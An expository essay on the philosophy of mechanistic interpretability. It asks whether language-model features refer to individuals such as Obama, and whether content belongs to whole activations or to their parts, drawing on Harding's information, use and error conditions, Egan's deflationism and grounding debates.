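# Whether Interpretability Features Refer to Entities, and Whether Content Belongs to Whole Activations or to Their Parts

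## Activations, features and what it means for one thing to represent another

Mechanistic interpretability studies which numbers a neural network computes on the way from input to output, and what those numbers do. Researchers in the field often describe their findings in terms of representation. They report that something inside a language model represents the Golden Gate Bridge, or Barack Obama, or the fact that a noun is plural. Such a report links part of the network to something outside it. The researchers may have picked out the wrong part, or they may have the right part and misdescribe what it represents. Philosophers have studied how words and thoughts come to stand for things for well over a century. Interpretability researchers took up the problem recently, and their central term, "feature", has two different meanings.

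### One sentence, many activations

A transformer is the type of network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models. Given the sentence "Barack Obama grew up in Hawaii", it first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. It then looks up a vector for each token, which is a row of numbers, a few thousand long in a mid-sized model. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, has 28 layers.

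A layer does two things at every token position. Its attention module brings in information from earlier positions, and its multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms what has arrived at that position. Neither one replaces the vector; each adds its output to what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the vector h after layer ℓ as a sum (leaving aside a rescaling step):

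h(ℓ) = h(0) + [Attn(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)]

Here h(0) is the vector from the initial lookup. This running total is the residual stream, and its value at one token position after one layer is an activation. If each of the six words is a single token, the sentence produces 6 × 28 = 168 activations in Qwen2.5-7B. The question of where the model represents Obama therefore has 168 possible answers, even if we consider only whole activations and not their parts.

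Researchers usually look at the last token of the name, because information in these models only flows forward through the text. At "Barack", the network has no access to "Obama" yet. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of the Space Needle in Seattle. At "Space", the text could still go on to "Space Jam" or "Space Station". By the last token, attention has been able to combine the name's tokens, and a good deal of information gathers there. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) takes the vector at a person's name and checks which words in the model's vocabulary it points to most strongly. For the American football player Joe Montana, in the older model GPT-J, the top words include "NFL", "quarterback", "retired" and "Award".

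### Neurons, directions and the tools for finding them

A neuron in a transformer is one unit of an MLP. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a pair of vectors, one that detects a pattern in the residual stream and one that writes an output back. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses "neuron" only where the architecture makes individual axes special, as an MLP does by applying a nonlinear function to each axis separately. The residual stream has no such function. If all its axes were rotated and the weights adjusted to match, the model would produce the same outputs, so there is no particular reason to expect the 500th number in a residual stream activation to mean anything by itself.

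A direction is a line in activation space, and a neuron's axis is a special case. The dot product φ·h, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, measures how far an activation h extends along a direction φ. The standard example of directions comes from older work on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty.

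To build a probe, researchers collect many activations, label each by some property of the input, such as whether a name belongs to a president, and train a simple classifier to predict the label. If the probe succeeds, researchers can read the property from the activation, but the network itself may not use it. Researchers can test this with an intervention, in which they change the activation and observe the effect on the output. When Yona's group reversed the sign of one neuron in layer 2 of Qwen2.5-7B, the model lost most of its recall of facts about Obama, while its recall of facts about Donald Trump barely changed.

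In superposition, a layer stores more properties than it has dimensions. A space of d dimensions has only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d, and a network can use those if some overlap is acceptable. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to store five properties in two dimensions. Once each property was absent from nine inputs in ten, the network arranged the five directions as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a signal of strength 1 along one direction also reads as about 0.31 along each neighbour and about −0.81 along each of the other two. A nonlinear step can remove the negative readings, and properties rarely interfere with one another if they seldom occur together. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, because neurons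 can respond to several unrelated things even when there are enough dimensions.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for undoing superposition, if superposition is in fact occurring. It is a second network trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each of its units, together with that unit's direction, is called a latent. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024. The researchers compared a random set of latents with the best-matching neurons and found almost no resemblance in meaning, so the SAE had not simply rediscovered the neurons.

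### Vehicle and content

Philosophers of mind distinguish the vehicle, which does the representing, from the content, which is what it represents. On a map, a printed blue line is a vehicle and a river is its content. In an animal's brain, the vehicle might be the firing rate of some cells and the content might be the presence of a predator. The philosopher Iwan Williams applied this distinction to interpretability in a 2024 post, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* In his account, the vehicle is something inside the network and the content is something outside it.

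*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defines vehicles and content more fully. A vehicle is an internal signal, or an aspect of the network's activity, that has the function of encoding content and acts on other vehicles to produce the output. The content is the external condition that the vehicle represents and that matters to the task: an object, property, category, relation or proposition. Correlation alone doesn't make a state a vehicle, because many states inside a network will correlate with mentions of Obama without having the function of representing him. A separate argument is needed to explain what gives a state that function.

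Williams's case for importing the distinction rests on how two founding papers use the word "feature". *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which began the study of "circuits" in image classifiers, says that "Features are connected by weights". Only something inside a network can have weights attached to it, so here a feature is a vehicle. But the paper also describes a neuron in the classifier InceptionV1 that responds separately to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and "not some subtle shared feature". That feature would be something in the pictures that cats and cars have in common. The paper's glossary doesn't quite settle which use is meant, since it defines a feature as "A scalar function of the input", a number computed from each image.

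*Toy Models of Superposition*, by contrast, starts with "features of the input" that a network represents as "directions in activation space". This separates the content, a property of the input, from its vehicle, a direction. To define "feature", Elhage and colleagues first consider counting any function of the input, but then cat-plus-car would be as much a feature as cat. They also consider counting only properties that humans can understand, but a network that predicts protein shapes might find a chemical structure nobody has a concept for yet. They provisionally settle on properties of the input to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. This definition makes a feature a content but identifies it through its vehicle. In their example, though, curve detectors turn up reliably across vision models "and so are a feature". This applies the term to the neurons that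 detect curves, when by their definition the feature should be the curve in the input.

In 2026, researchers use "feature" both for a pattern in the data and for the vehicle that represents it in the model. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, call the pattern a feature and the direction that encodes it a "feature vector". For Barez and colleagues, a feature is a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. Researchers who use the word for the vehicle also disagree about which vehicle it is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, linear directions, dictionary elements and circuit components as things researchers call features, and attributes the variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

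This ambiguity can change whether a sentence is true. A reader who commented under Williams's post thought it might be one of the less confusing ambiguities around the word, since in both senses a feature is a part of some whole that someone has taken apart. It would be harmless if vehicles and contents paired off one to one, because "the curve feature" could then name the pair. But in InceptionV1, the neuron for cats and cars is one vehicle with several contents. Olah and colleagues also found a clean car detector in one layer whose signal the next layer spreads over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, so one content has several vehicles. If someone says of that later layer that "this layer has a car feature", the sentence is true if it means that the layer represents cars, but false if it means that some neuron there is *the* car neuron.

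The single word therefore covers two questions. The first is what the network represents, which in Williams's example could be dogs or merely fluffy-looking things. The second is which part of the network represents it. A result can help answer one question and reveal almost nothing about the other. Someone may show that a model's activations for Obama differ reliably from those for every other politician, and still not know whether the content is the man, his name or his presidency, or which of several thousand numbers carry it.

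### Ascribing a property and referring to an individual

"Content" itself covers several different things. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, writes that patterns of activity in a network "might represent Paris, or cats, or happiness". Paris is one particular city, cats are a category, and happiness is a condition that many creatures can be in. (Chalmers's own concern is with whole propositions. A network in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".)

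A researcher who says that an activation "represents Obama" might mean that it carries a property such as being a president, which is true of more than forty Americans. They might mean that it carries the category *person*, which is true of billions, or that it refers to Obama and nobody else. The distinction between properties and categories is not sharp, and "president" could count as either. Reference to an individual is different in kind, because it is a relation to exactly one thing, whereas a property or category can apply to any number.

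In "Barack Obama is a Democrat", the first example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003), the name picks out a man and the rest of the sentence ascribes something to him. The entry also recounts a case from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Many people know nothing about Richard Feynman except that he was a physicist. "A physicist" doesn't single anyone out, yet when these people wonder who Feynman is, they are wondering about him. If Kripke is right, someone can refer to an individual without having a description that fits only him.

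A set of properties can fit exactly one person without referring to that person. For example, Obama is the only former president who is a Democrat and was raised in Hawaii. The difference between fitting and referring matters when one of the properties is wrong. Suppose a model's state combines "44th president" with "native of Chicago". Obama was born in Honolulu, so this combination is true of nobody. If the state only ascribes properties, it applies to no one. The model has a false belief about Obama's birthplace, or something like one, only if the state refers to him.

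The distinction between referring and attributing does not depend on names or sentences. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, the philosopher draws a similar distinction within perception. Seeing something as *that red sphere* involves attributing redness and roundness, and it also involves a pointing element, the "that", which fixes on one object. Burge holds that perception never refers without also attributing something. So finding many attributes in an activation is not evidence for or against its also referring. The words that came out of the Joe Montana vector, such as "quarterback", "NFL" and "retired", are true of many men. They support the claim that the vector carries properties of Montana, but leave open whether anything in it picks out Montana himself.

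### The question of level

Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, asked anyone who ascribes content to a neural network to specify what type of entity bears it. There are three main candidates for the type of entity that bears content about Obama.

The vehicle could be the whole activation at the last token of George's name. Later layers receive this activation, which contains everything the network has gathered about him by then. But one activation may represent several people at once. *Slot Machines* (2026) describes probing experiments on Qwen3-32B with prompts that introduce eight characters one after another, and concludes that a single token position can represent more than one of them. If the vector at some full stop contains information about both George and the character before him, the whole vector can hardly represent George alone.

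Or it could be a part of the activation. Researchers have several rival ways of dividing one up, into neurons, directions or SAE latents among others, and the Obama neuron that Yona and colleagues found is about as small as a part can get. (Their causal evidence is much weaker in the other models they tried.)

The remaining candidate is a relation among several activations. A dot on a map stands for a particular town largely because of where it lies among the other dots, and Williams and colleagues point to a family of philosophical theories that explain content through such structural correspondences. The activation for Obama might then get its content from its relations to the activations for Biden, Chicago and the Senate. The relation could also hold within a single sentence, between the activation at "Obama" and the activation at "Hawaii".

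These candidates may be compatible. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition, and think the best level to work at depends on what one wants to explain. A direction might carry *president* wherever it appears, while reference to a particular president, if there is any, might belong to the whole vector or to its position among other vectors. The question of level therefore has to be answered separately for properties, categories and reference to individuals.

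## Three conditions on representing: information, use and the possibility of error

A state can correlate with mentions of Obama without representing him, so a claim about content needs further evidence. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023) worked out what that evidence could be. She starts with a made-up example of the sort of explanation researchers often give. BERT, an older language model from Google, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and someone suggests that the model mistook "waltzes" for a verb. To check this suggestion, researchers first need to know what would have to happen inside BERT for it to be true.

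Her framework divides the network into two parts. The upstream part turns an input s, such as a sentence, into an activation h(s), and the downstream part turns h(s) into the output. In a transformer, the division might fall after layer 12 at the last token, with the lower layers upstream and the higher ones downstream. This is a simplification, because information can also reach the output through other token positions. The network performs a task D, which consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. A property Z has a fixed list of labels, such as *singular* and *plural*, and each input has a correct label.

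Harding proposes that the activations represent Z if they carry information about Z, the network uses that information to perform the task, and an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent Z. She draws these conditions from existing philosophy of cognitive science, including Shea's more recent work, and offers them as building blocks for a theory, not as a full definition. She also fixes the task in advance, which avoids the question of whether a model trained on text represents things in the world or only words.

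### Information, and why a probe's loss bounds it

The standard measure of how much an activation reveals about a property is mutual information:

I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h)

H(Z) is the entropy of the property, the average uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the activation. H(Z|h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half the sentences in a task have singular subjects and half have plural ones, H(Z) is 1 bit. If the activation always revealed whether the subject was singular or plural, H(Z|h) would be 0 and the mutual information would be 1 bit.

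Nobody can compute H(Z|h) directly, since that would require the true odds of each label for every possible activation. A probe supplies estimated odds. Its cross-entropy loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability it assigned to the correct label, and this loss has two components:

loss = H(Z|h) + a penalty for the gap between the probe's odds and the true odds

The penalty is never negative, so the loss is at least as large as H(Z|h). Subtracting the loss from H(Z) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information. If a probe for number has an expected loss of 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 bits about number. A cruder probe with a loss of 0.6 bits would give a lower bound of only 0.4 bits, even though the activations carry the same information, so a probe's poor performance can't show that information is missing.

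Harding counts the information condition as met when some probe's loss is below a chosen threshold on held-out inputs. This is easy to satisfy because activations preserve most of what is in the input. The input sentence determines whether its subject is singular, so a powerful enough probe could work out the answer itself.

### The pattern across inputs as the primary vehicle

Mutual information measures how two things vary together. A single activation is a fixed list of a few thousand numbers, so its mutual information with anything is zero, and asking how much information it carries about grammatical number has no useful answer. Similarly, a lamp in a window can signal that the coast is clear only if it is sometimes off, and only to someone who knows the code.

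Harding concludes that the primary vehicle is the whole pattern of activations across the inputs of the task:

h(D) = {h(s) | s ∈ D}

A single activation carries information only as a member of this pattern, and only relative to some way of decoding the pattern, such as a successful probe. For a probe g, Harding defines the information in one activation as −H(g(h(s))), the negative entropy of the probe's output. If the probe assigns probability 0.95 to *plural* and 0.05 to *singular*, the entropy is 0.29 bits, so the activation scores −0.29 on a scale from −1 (even odds) to 0 (certainty). The score depends on how definite the output is, not on whether it is correct, so it would be the same if the subject were singular.

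This complicates the choice between whole activations and their parts, because Harding's vehicle is a set of whole activations, one per input, all taken from the same place in the network. Her framework also distinguishes the claim that the pattern represents number from the claim that the activation for one sentence represents *this* subject as plural. By the same reasoning, "this activation represents Obama" is short for a claim about how activations at that layer vary with the person under discussion, so running only prompts about Obama would provide no evidence for it.

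### Use, when nobody knows how the downstream part decodes

Harding tests for use by asking whether the output would get worse if someone reduced the information about number in h(s), as the downstream part decodes it, and left the activation otherwise unchanged. It is hard both to reduce the information as the downstream part decodes it and to leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

Researchers can give a complete low-level account of what happens to h(s) by listing every multiplication the downstream layers perform, but no step in that list is marked "read off the number". If the downstream part consisted of a probe followed by some further computation on the probe's answer, an experimenter could overwrite that answer. But real layers process many properties at once and never make any of those answers explicit.

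Harding gets around this by using probes in place of the unknown decoder. She considers all the probes that succeed and could plausibly resemble what the downstream part does. She narrows this set with two rough rules, which she treats as open to revision. A probe should be linear, since there is some evidence that networks decode linearly even when they are highly nonlinear overall. A probe is also excluded if a smaller one of the same type does just as well. Harding regards the full question of which probes belong in the set as unsolved.

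An intervention a satisfies her "ablate" condition if it makes every stand-in g less certain:

H(g(a(h(s)))) > H(g(h(s)))

If the intervention moves the probe's answer from 0.95 against 0.05 to even odds, the entropy rises from 0.29 bits to 1 bit. A smaller rise, to 0.72 bits for an answer of 0.8 against 0.2, would also satisfy the condition. But the entropy has to rise for *all* the stand-ins. If the downstream part decodes number in a way the intervention missed, the output will stay the same and the experimenter will wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the information. In practice researchers can only train several probes and treat them as a sample.

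The output then has to degrade "in an expected way". In an example Harding credits to an anonymous referee, a model continues "the man with the children" with a probability of 99% for "is" and 1% for "are". If the ablation changes these to 50% each, that is good evidence that the model was using grammatical number. If the model switches to 99% "was" and 1% "were", it may be doing worse at the task, but it still distinguishes singular from plural as well as before. The ablation also shouldn't harm performance on inputs where number makes no difference. If it does, it has probably damaged something else.

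### One vehicle, many properties

The other qualification was that the activation should stay otherwise unchanged. Harding's example is "The man with the children ... at us", where BERT fills the gap and correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". A researcher suspects that BERT is using the grammatical number of the nouns. They intervene to remove information about number, and BERT becomes indifferent between the two verbs, as they predicted. Unknown to them, the intervention has also scrambled information about the sentence's structure. "Man" is singular and "children" is plural, so a model without information about which noun governs the verb could be indifferent even if it had perfect information about the number of each noun.

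This can happen because the same activations carry both properties. (The two properties needn't be correlated with each other for this.) Harding therefore adds a "control" condition, which says that for every other property Y, the stand-in probes for Y should give nearly the same answers before and after:

D_KL(g_Y(h(s)) || g_Y(a(h(s)))) ≈ 0

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and is zero only when they match. A full ablate intervention must satisfy this condition for every Y and also make the probes for Z less certain.

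Researchers cannot check every other property, so Harding suggests probing for as many as possible, since extra probes take little compute, and preferring interventions that change the activation as little as possible. Researchers can also compare the disturbance an intervention causes with that from a random change of the same size, or look for inputs that have one property but not the other. Harding allows that if two properties always occurred together in the training data, there may be no fact about which one the activations represent. This is a concern for named entities, because "mentions Obama" and "mentions the 44th president" are true of nearly the same texts. A researcher would need unusual prompts to distinguish them, perhaps alternative histories in which someone else won in 2008.

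The control condition gives researchers a reason to look for parts of activations, even though in principle the vehicle is the whole pattern. To change grammatical number and leave sentence structure alone, an experimenter has to find something within each activation that varies with number and nothing else. The simplest candidate is a direction. If number lay along one direction and everything else lay along directions perpendicular to it, moving the activation along the number direction would change number alone. Researchers therefore need parts to test claims about one property at a time, even if they have no view on whether the content of an activation is built up from the contents of its parts.

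One established method for removing a property from a model's activations repeatedly finds and deletes the directions from which linear probes can read it, until no linear probe succeeds. Harding points out that this can disturb other properties, and is bound to disturb some if there are more properties than dimensions. Under superposition, there are supposed to be more properties than dimensions.

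The parts also needn't be individual neurons or groups of neurons. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a small network trained to judge whether the relation between one pair of objects (same or different) matches the relation between another pair. A natural algorithm would work out whether the objects in each pair are the same, then compare the two answers. Geiger and others had earlier looked for groups of neurons that carried those intermediate answers and found none, but both answers appeared once they rotated the activation space of a hidden layer.

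Rotation is a modest transformation of the activation space, but allowing any transformation at all would make the search for intermediate answers uninformative. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 theorem by Sutter and others that if transformations are unlimited, any network that solves a task and meets some mild conditions counts as implementing *any* algorithm for it. Researchers could then "find" whatever intermediate answers they liked. Geiger and colleagues accept all of these as implementations, but they think an algorithm explains a network's competence only if it helps to predict what the network will do with new inputs. A child who really compares "same" with "same" should also cope when up and down arrows replace the faces. If the child can't, then whatever carried the answer for faces didn't represent sameness in general. Testing new inputs therefore gives researchers a reason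 to prefer some parts over others that work equally well on the original inputs.

### Error

Misrepresenting a property is different from failing to represent it. A pattern that carries no information about part of speech doesn't represent it at all. In the "waltzes" case, the pattern carries that information, but the downstream part processes this particular activation as though the word were a verb.

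Harding tests for misrepresentation with a "correct" intervention, which moves every stand-in probe's answer closer to the truth, under the same control condition as before. Suppose a probe gives *noun* a probability of 0.1 for "waltzes". The true answer is *noun* with probability 1, so the probe's answer diverges from the truth by −log₂ 0.1, or 3.3 bits. An intervention that raised the probability to 0.8 would cut this to 0.3 bits. If BERT then assigned a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, that would support the explanation that the original activation misrepresented the word. If BERT's answer didn't improve, the researcher would have to look at another layer or abandon the explanation.

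A researcher could instead copy in an activation from another sentence that BERT handles correctly, which might seem simpler. Harding thinks this would test something subtly different from what the researcher wants to know, which is what would have happened if the original activation had represented the word correctly. The copied activation might misrepresent part of speech, or it might differ from the original in other ways.

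This condition requires only that error be possible, but its test detects errors that actually occur. If a network never made a mistake on a task, there would be nothing to correct, even though its activations might still be capable of misrepresenting.

### What later writers kept

The information and use conditions have gained acceptance. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes the claim that a property becomes linearly decodable from the claim that later computation uses it, and says that the question of whether the hypothesis is true is not well defined until someone specifies which claim is meant. The third condition, that error be possible, has had a more mixed reception.

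Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt all three conditions and call a pattern of activations a representation if it satisfies them. But they change the test for error. They patch information about a property from one activation into another that lacks it, and check whether the model becomes more likely to mistake the input for one that has the property. This is close to a second test of use. It shows that researchers can cause a mistake by changing the activation, which is weaker than showing that the model made a mistake and that correcting the activation fixes it.

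Chalmers accepts that information and use both matter, but he thinks the possibility of misrepresentation does little to determine what a state represents. He sees it instead as a requirement on theories of content, since a theory that did not allow for error would be a bad one.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, drops the condition that a representation must be able to misrepresent. Harding included it because misrepresentation should help explain failure, as representation helps explain success. Yetman replies with the example of a map of Toronto that shows the highways correctly and everything else incorrectly. A driver who stays on the highways will do as well with it as with a perfect map, while someone who holds an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost. So accuracy alone explains neither success nor failure. That seems right, but it is an argument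 against tying content tightly to success. The faulty map still misrepresents Toronto, so the example doesn't show that something could represent without being able to misrepresent.

Yetman's other objection is stronger. Harding's conditions establish only that a network represents a property *in task D*. A map of Toronto should help explain trips between any two points in the city, not only the trip from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. Yetman therefore asks for information that supports robust behaviour across the situations where the thing represented matters. This would be a demanding standard for a named person. An activation might help a model complete "Obama was born in" but have no effect on its answers about his presidency or his family. It would pass Harding's test for the birthplace task, but it would be odd to say on that basis that it represented Obama.

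Harding's later work with Geiger and Icard raises a deeper difficulty about error. Suppose the network that compares pairs treats two different objects as the same. Researchers could say that it runs the comparison algorithm and has misrepresented this pair, or that it perfectly runs a slightly different algorithm with this exception built in. The second description fits the network better. To say that the network made an error, researchers have to prefer the less accurate description, perhaps because it is simpler or because a larger system treats the output as a mistake and corrects it. If that preference comes from the researchers, then the error apparently comes from them too.

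### Whether content explains anything

The philosopher Frances Egan holds that this is always the case, and summarises her recent book in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* (Egan 2026). On her view, a scientific theory of a mental capacity specifies a mathematical function, the algorithm that computes it, and the physical structures involved. It also includes what she calls an ecological component, which covers facts about the normal environment, such as which outside conditions reliably go with which internal states. Together these explain why the capacity works. She regards content as a "gloss" that scientists add to help connect the theory with what they set out to explain.

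One of Egan's examples is a mechanism in early vision that takes in light intensities and computes how sharply they change across the image. Scientists may say that its output represents an edge, but the mathematics and the facts about where sharp changes occur would explain just as much without the word "represents". She also discusses a state in a frog's visual system that correlates with flies, frog food and small dark moving things. In her view, scientists choose which of these to say the state represents according to what they want to explain, whether that is the frog's ecological niche, its survival or how it catches prey. A state is accurate or mistaken only relative to the content they assign it.

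If she is right about brains, her view seems to fit neural networks even better, because their arithmetic is fully known. That arithmetic, together with the fact that singular and plural subjects produce different activations, seems to explain BERT's choice of "waves". Harding's tests would still be worth running, because they show which correlations affect the output, but they wouldn't reveal what an activation was about. Harding herself says that her conditions do little to make content determinate. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that any serious theory must make content determinate, since a state stands in causal and statistical relations to many things at once.

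In *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, a reply published in *Philosophy of Science*, Heemskerk (2025) accepts Egan's two standards for when content belongs in a theory. Scientists must use content to tell states apart, so that a change of content would be a change in the system, and something other than their own convenience must determine the content. Heemskerk argues that Chang and Tsao's 2017 study of face recognition in macaques meets both standards. Chang and Tsao describe each face with 50 numbers, 25 for shape and 25 for appearance, such as skin texture, and find two types of cell. Both types compute the same function, a dot product between the face's 50 numbers and the cell's own list of 50, but one type responds to shape and the other to appearance. Heemskerk reasons that since the function is the same, content must distinguish them.

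Egan can reply that a dot product with one list of numbers is a different function from a dot product with another list. Heemskerk anticipates this and responds that the numbers only record what the cell responds to and no mathematical principle fixes them, so the lists are arbitrary until someone says what they correspond to in a face. This response is less persuasive for a language model, because the trained weights fix the directions, and two directions differ mathematically whether or not anyone knows what they correspond to.

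Heemskerk's stronger point is that content is limited to differences that upstream processes can detect and downstream processes can decode. Neither limit depends on the scientist's interests. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times a second for blue, but the neurons downstream can't register anything above 50. The animal couldn't tell the colours apart, even though a scientist with an electrode could. Harding has a similar reason for using only probes that could plausibly stand in for the downstream part. This restriction rules out many candidates that correlation alone would allow, but some indeterminacy remains, which Heemskerk accepts.

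Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, raise a different objection to Egan, who thinks that vehicles are real and contents are glosses. They argue that neuroscientists find vehicles by looking for signals that correlate with a variable they have provisionally taken to be the content, and then revise the vehicle and the content together. If content is needed to find the vehicles, it is hard to see how it could lie outside the theory. Probing works the same way, since training a probe for grammatical number requires first labelling sentences as singular or plural. When a commenter put a similar objection to Egan, she replied that describing the *target* of an explanation in terms of content doesn't make the explanation itself depend on content. Sparse autoencoders are also a partial counterexample to the objection, because they find directions without labels, and researchers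 try to say what the directions represent only afterwards.

Even if Heemskerk is right, the defence covers fewer contents than one might expect. Chang and Tsao defined "shape" exactly, using landmarks marked by hand on photographs. They gave no such definition of "face", so Heemskerk classes the claim that these cells represent faces as a gloss. By that standard, the label "Obama" for a direction that responds to his name is also a gloss, at least until whoever applies it can specify which differences between inputs the direction tracks and which of those the later layers can decode.

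## What could make a text-trained model's state about a thing and not only its name

Even if a direction in a language model passes all of Harding's tests for the topic of coconuts, its content can remain in doubt. It might represent the fruit, or only the word "coconut", or the statistics of which words appear near that word. These go together almost perfectly in ordinary text, and Harding's framework doesn't require a choice between them. But anyone who says that an activation refers to Obama, and not just to his name, has to choose. Philosophers offer several accounts of what could settle the matter, and the accounts differ on how large a part of the network could refer.

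### The octopus on the telegraph cable

The best-known argument that a text-trained model can't connect words to things comes from Bender and Koller's 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU*. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is good at statistics, and gradually learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself, much as B would have. It may reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has no way of connecting the signal with the fruit. Bender and Koller think a model trained only on text is in the same position.

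They ask whether such a model can learn what language means. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies their thought experiment to internal states. He thinks it is most forceful if a state can acquire content about the outside world only through causal or informational relations to it. The argument also needs those relations to be fairly direct. The octopus has a causal link to coconuts, because the signals about them came from people who had handled them, so the argument works only if a link through other people's words doesn't count.

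Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, challenge this with a thought experiment. They imagine brain implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do over their lifetimes, and a network trained to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The recordings would include plenty of coconuts, but the network, like a language model, would still have learned only from records of other creatures' contact with the world. If learning from second-hand data rules out reference, then this network's states don't refer either. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that training on images is neither necessary nor sufficient for a state to refer, so the problem remains for the many current models that also take images as input.

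### Causal links that run through text

A causal or informational account relies on the conditions of information and use, and also requires that some causal process produce the correlation. To extend this account to language models, Coelho Mollo and Millière compare them to people who can think about enriched uranium even though they know of it only from what others have said or written. A model that learned from the same texts would also be connected to uranium through testimony.

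Williams doubts that the correlations are good enough. An internal state may correlate with the word "coconut", but people often write about things that are absent, long gone or fictional. Information theory makes the difficulty precise. If a state depends on the world only through the text, then

I(state; coconut nearby) ≤ I(text; coconut nearby)

If people are no more likely to have a coconut nearby when they write about coconuts than when they don't, the right-hand side is zero and so is the left. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that they mean a different sort of information. Text reflects general facts about how the world is organised, such as that coconuts grow on palms, and a network can learn these even if no coconut was near the writer. This seems right, but it makes the content harder to assign to a state, because the general facts shape the trained weights, whereas the activation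 that a researcher labels "coconut" varies with the prompt.

A related problem is which link in the causal chain a state represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* explains it with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's example of a brain state that dogs cause. Reflected light and a retinal image come between the dog and the state, so why does the state represent the dog and not one of those? And if a horse in bad light sometimes causes the same state, why doesn't it represent *dog or horse in bad light*, in which case it would never be wrong? The paper concludes that correlation alone can't answer either question. For a language model the chain is longer, and the word is closer to the activation than the fruit is. By the inequality above, an activation that depends on the fruit only through the word can't carry more information about the fruit than the word does, so an account based on information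 alone will tend to favour the word.

Informational accounts allow content to belong to a single neuron or direction as well as to a whole activation, since any of these can correlate with something.

### A function acquired through training

On teleosemantic theories, a state represents what it has the function of carrying information about, and it gets that function from whatever process selected it. Neurons in the early visual cortex have the function of detecting edges because natural selection favoured animals whose neurons did so. If one of them fires when there is no edge, it has failed at its function, so these theories allow for error.

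Egan used the frog that snaps at flies to argue that scientists choose what its visual state represents. In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Shea gives an answer that doesn't depend on their choice. Frogs keep snapping at small dark moving things because those things have usually been flies, or at least nutritious. So a frog that catches an inedible pellet has failed at its task, even though the pellet was small, dark and moving. Natural selection can set a task in this way, and Shea allows that learning from feedback and a behaviour's contribution to the individual's survival can too.

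This makes Shea's version easier to apply to machines. Older versions that rely on evolution have trouble with Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact duplicate of a person that lightning creates by accident in a swamp. Swampman has no evolutionary history, so on those versions none of his states would represent anything. Shea accepts this for the moment of creation, but thinks that Swampman's states would acquire content once he began to learn from success and failure.

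For a language model, then, the question is what its training rewarded. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and that hardly anyone has heard yet. A model that completes "The capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw" is wrong about Poland, but it has predicted the most likely next word. In pre-training, where a network learns to predict the next token of existing texts, the feedback depends only on whether the prediction matches the text, not on whether it is true. Fine-tuning on human feedback is different because raters judge answers partly on honesty and accuracy, and their ratings change the model. Williams, like Coelho Mollo and Millière, concludes that fine-tuning can give a model tasks in which success depends on the world.

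*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), the published version of the argument, sets two conditions for reference. A state must have suitable causal and informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. In a summary for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière explain that states which help a model give true answers persist through fine-tuning because of the information they carry. One odd consequence is that a direction's numbers could stay the same through fine-tuning while its content changed from word patterns to Warsaw, and a probe would give the same readings before and after.

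The main objection is that this history isn't the right kind. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu argues that teleosemantics gained its credibility from animals selected for feeding and fleeing, whereas a language model's connection to the world is secondhand, through its human raters. The objection has some force because raters reward what they believe, so fine-tuning will reinforce any mistake they all share. But children also learn most of what they know from adults who correct them, and adults share mistakes too. The objection therefore needs a reason why a secondhand connection is acceptable for children but not for models. Children's direct contact with other things might be that reason, but Cojocariu would then have to explain how it helps them think about uranium, which most of them never encounter.

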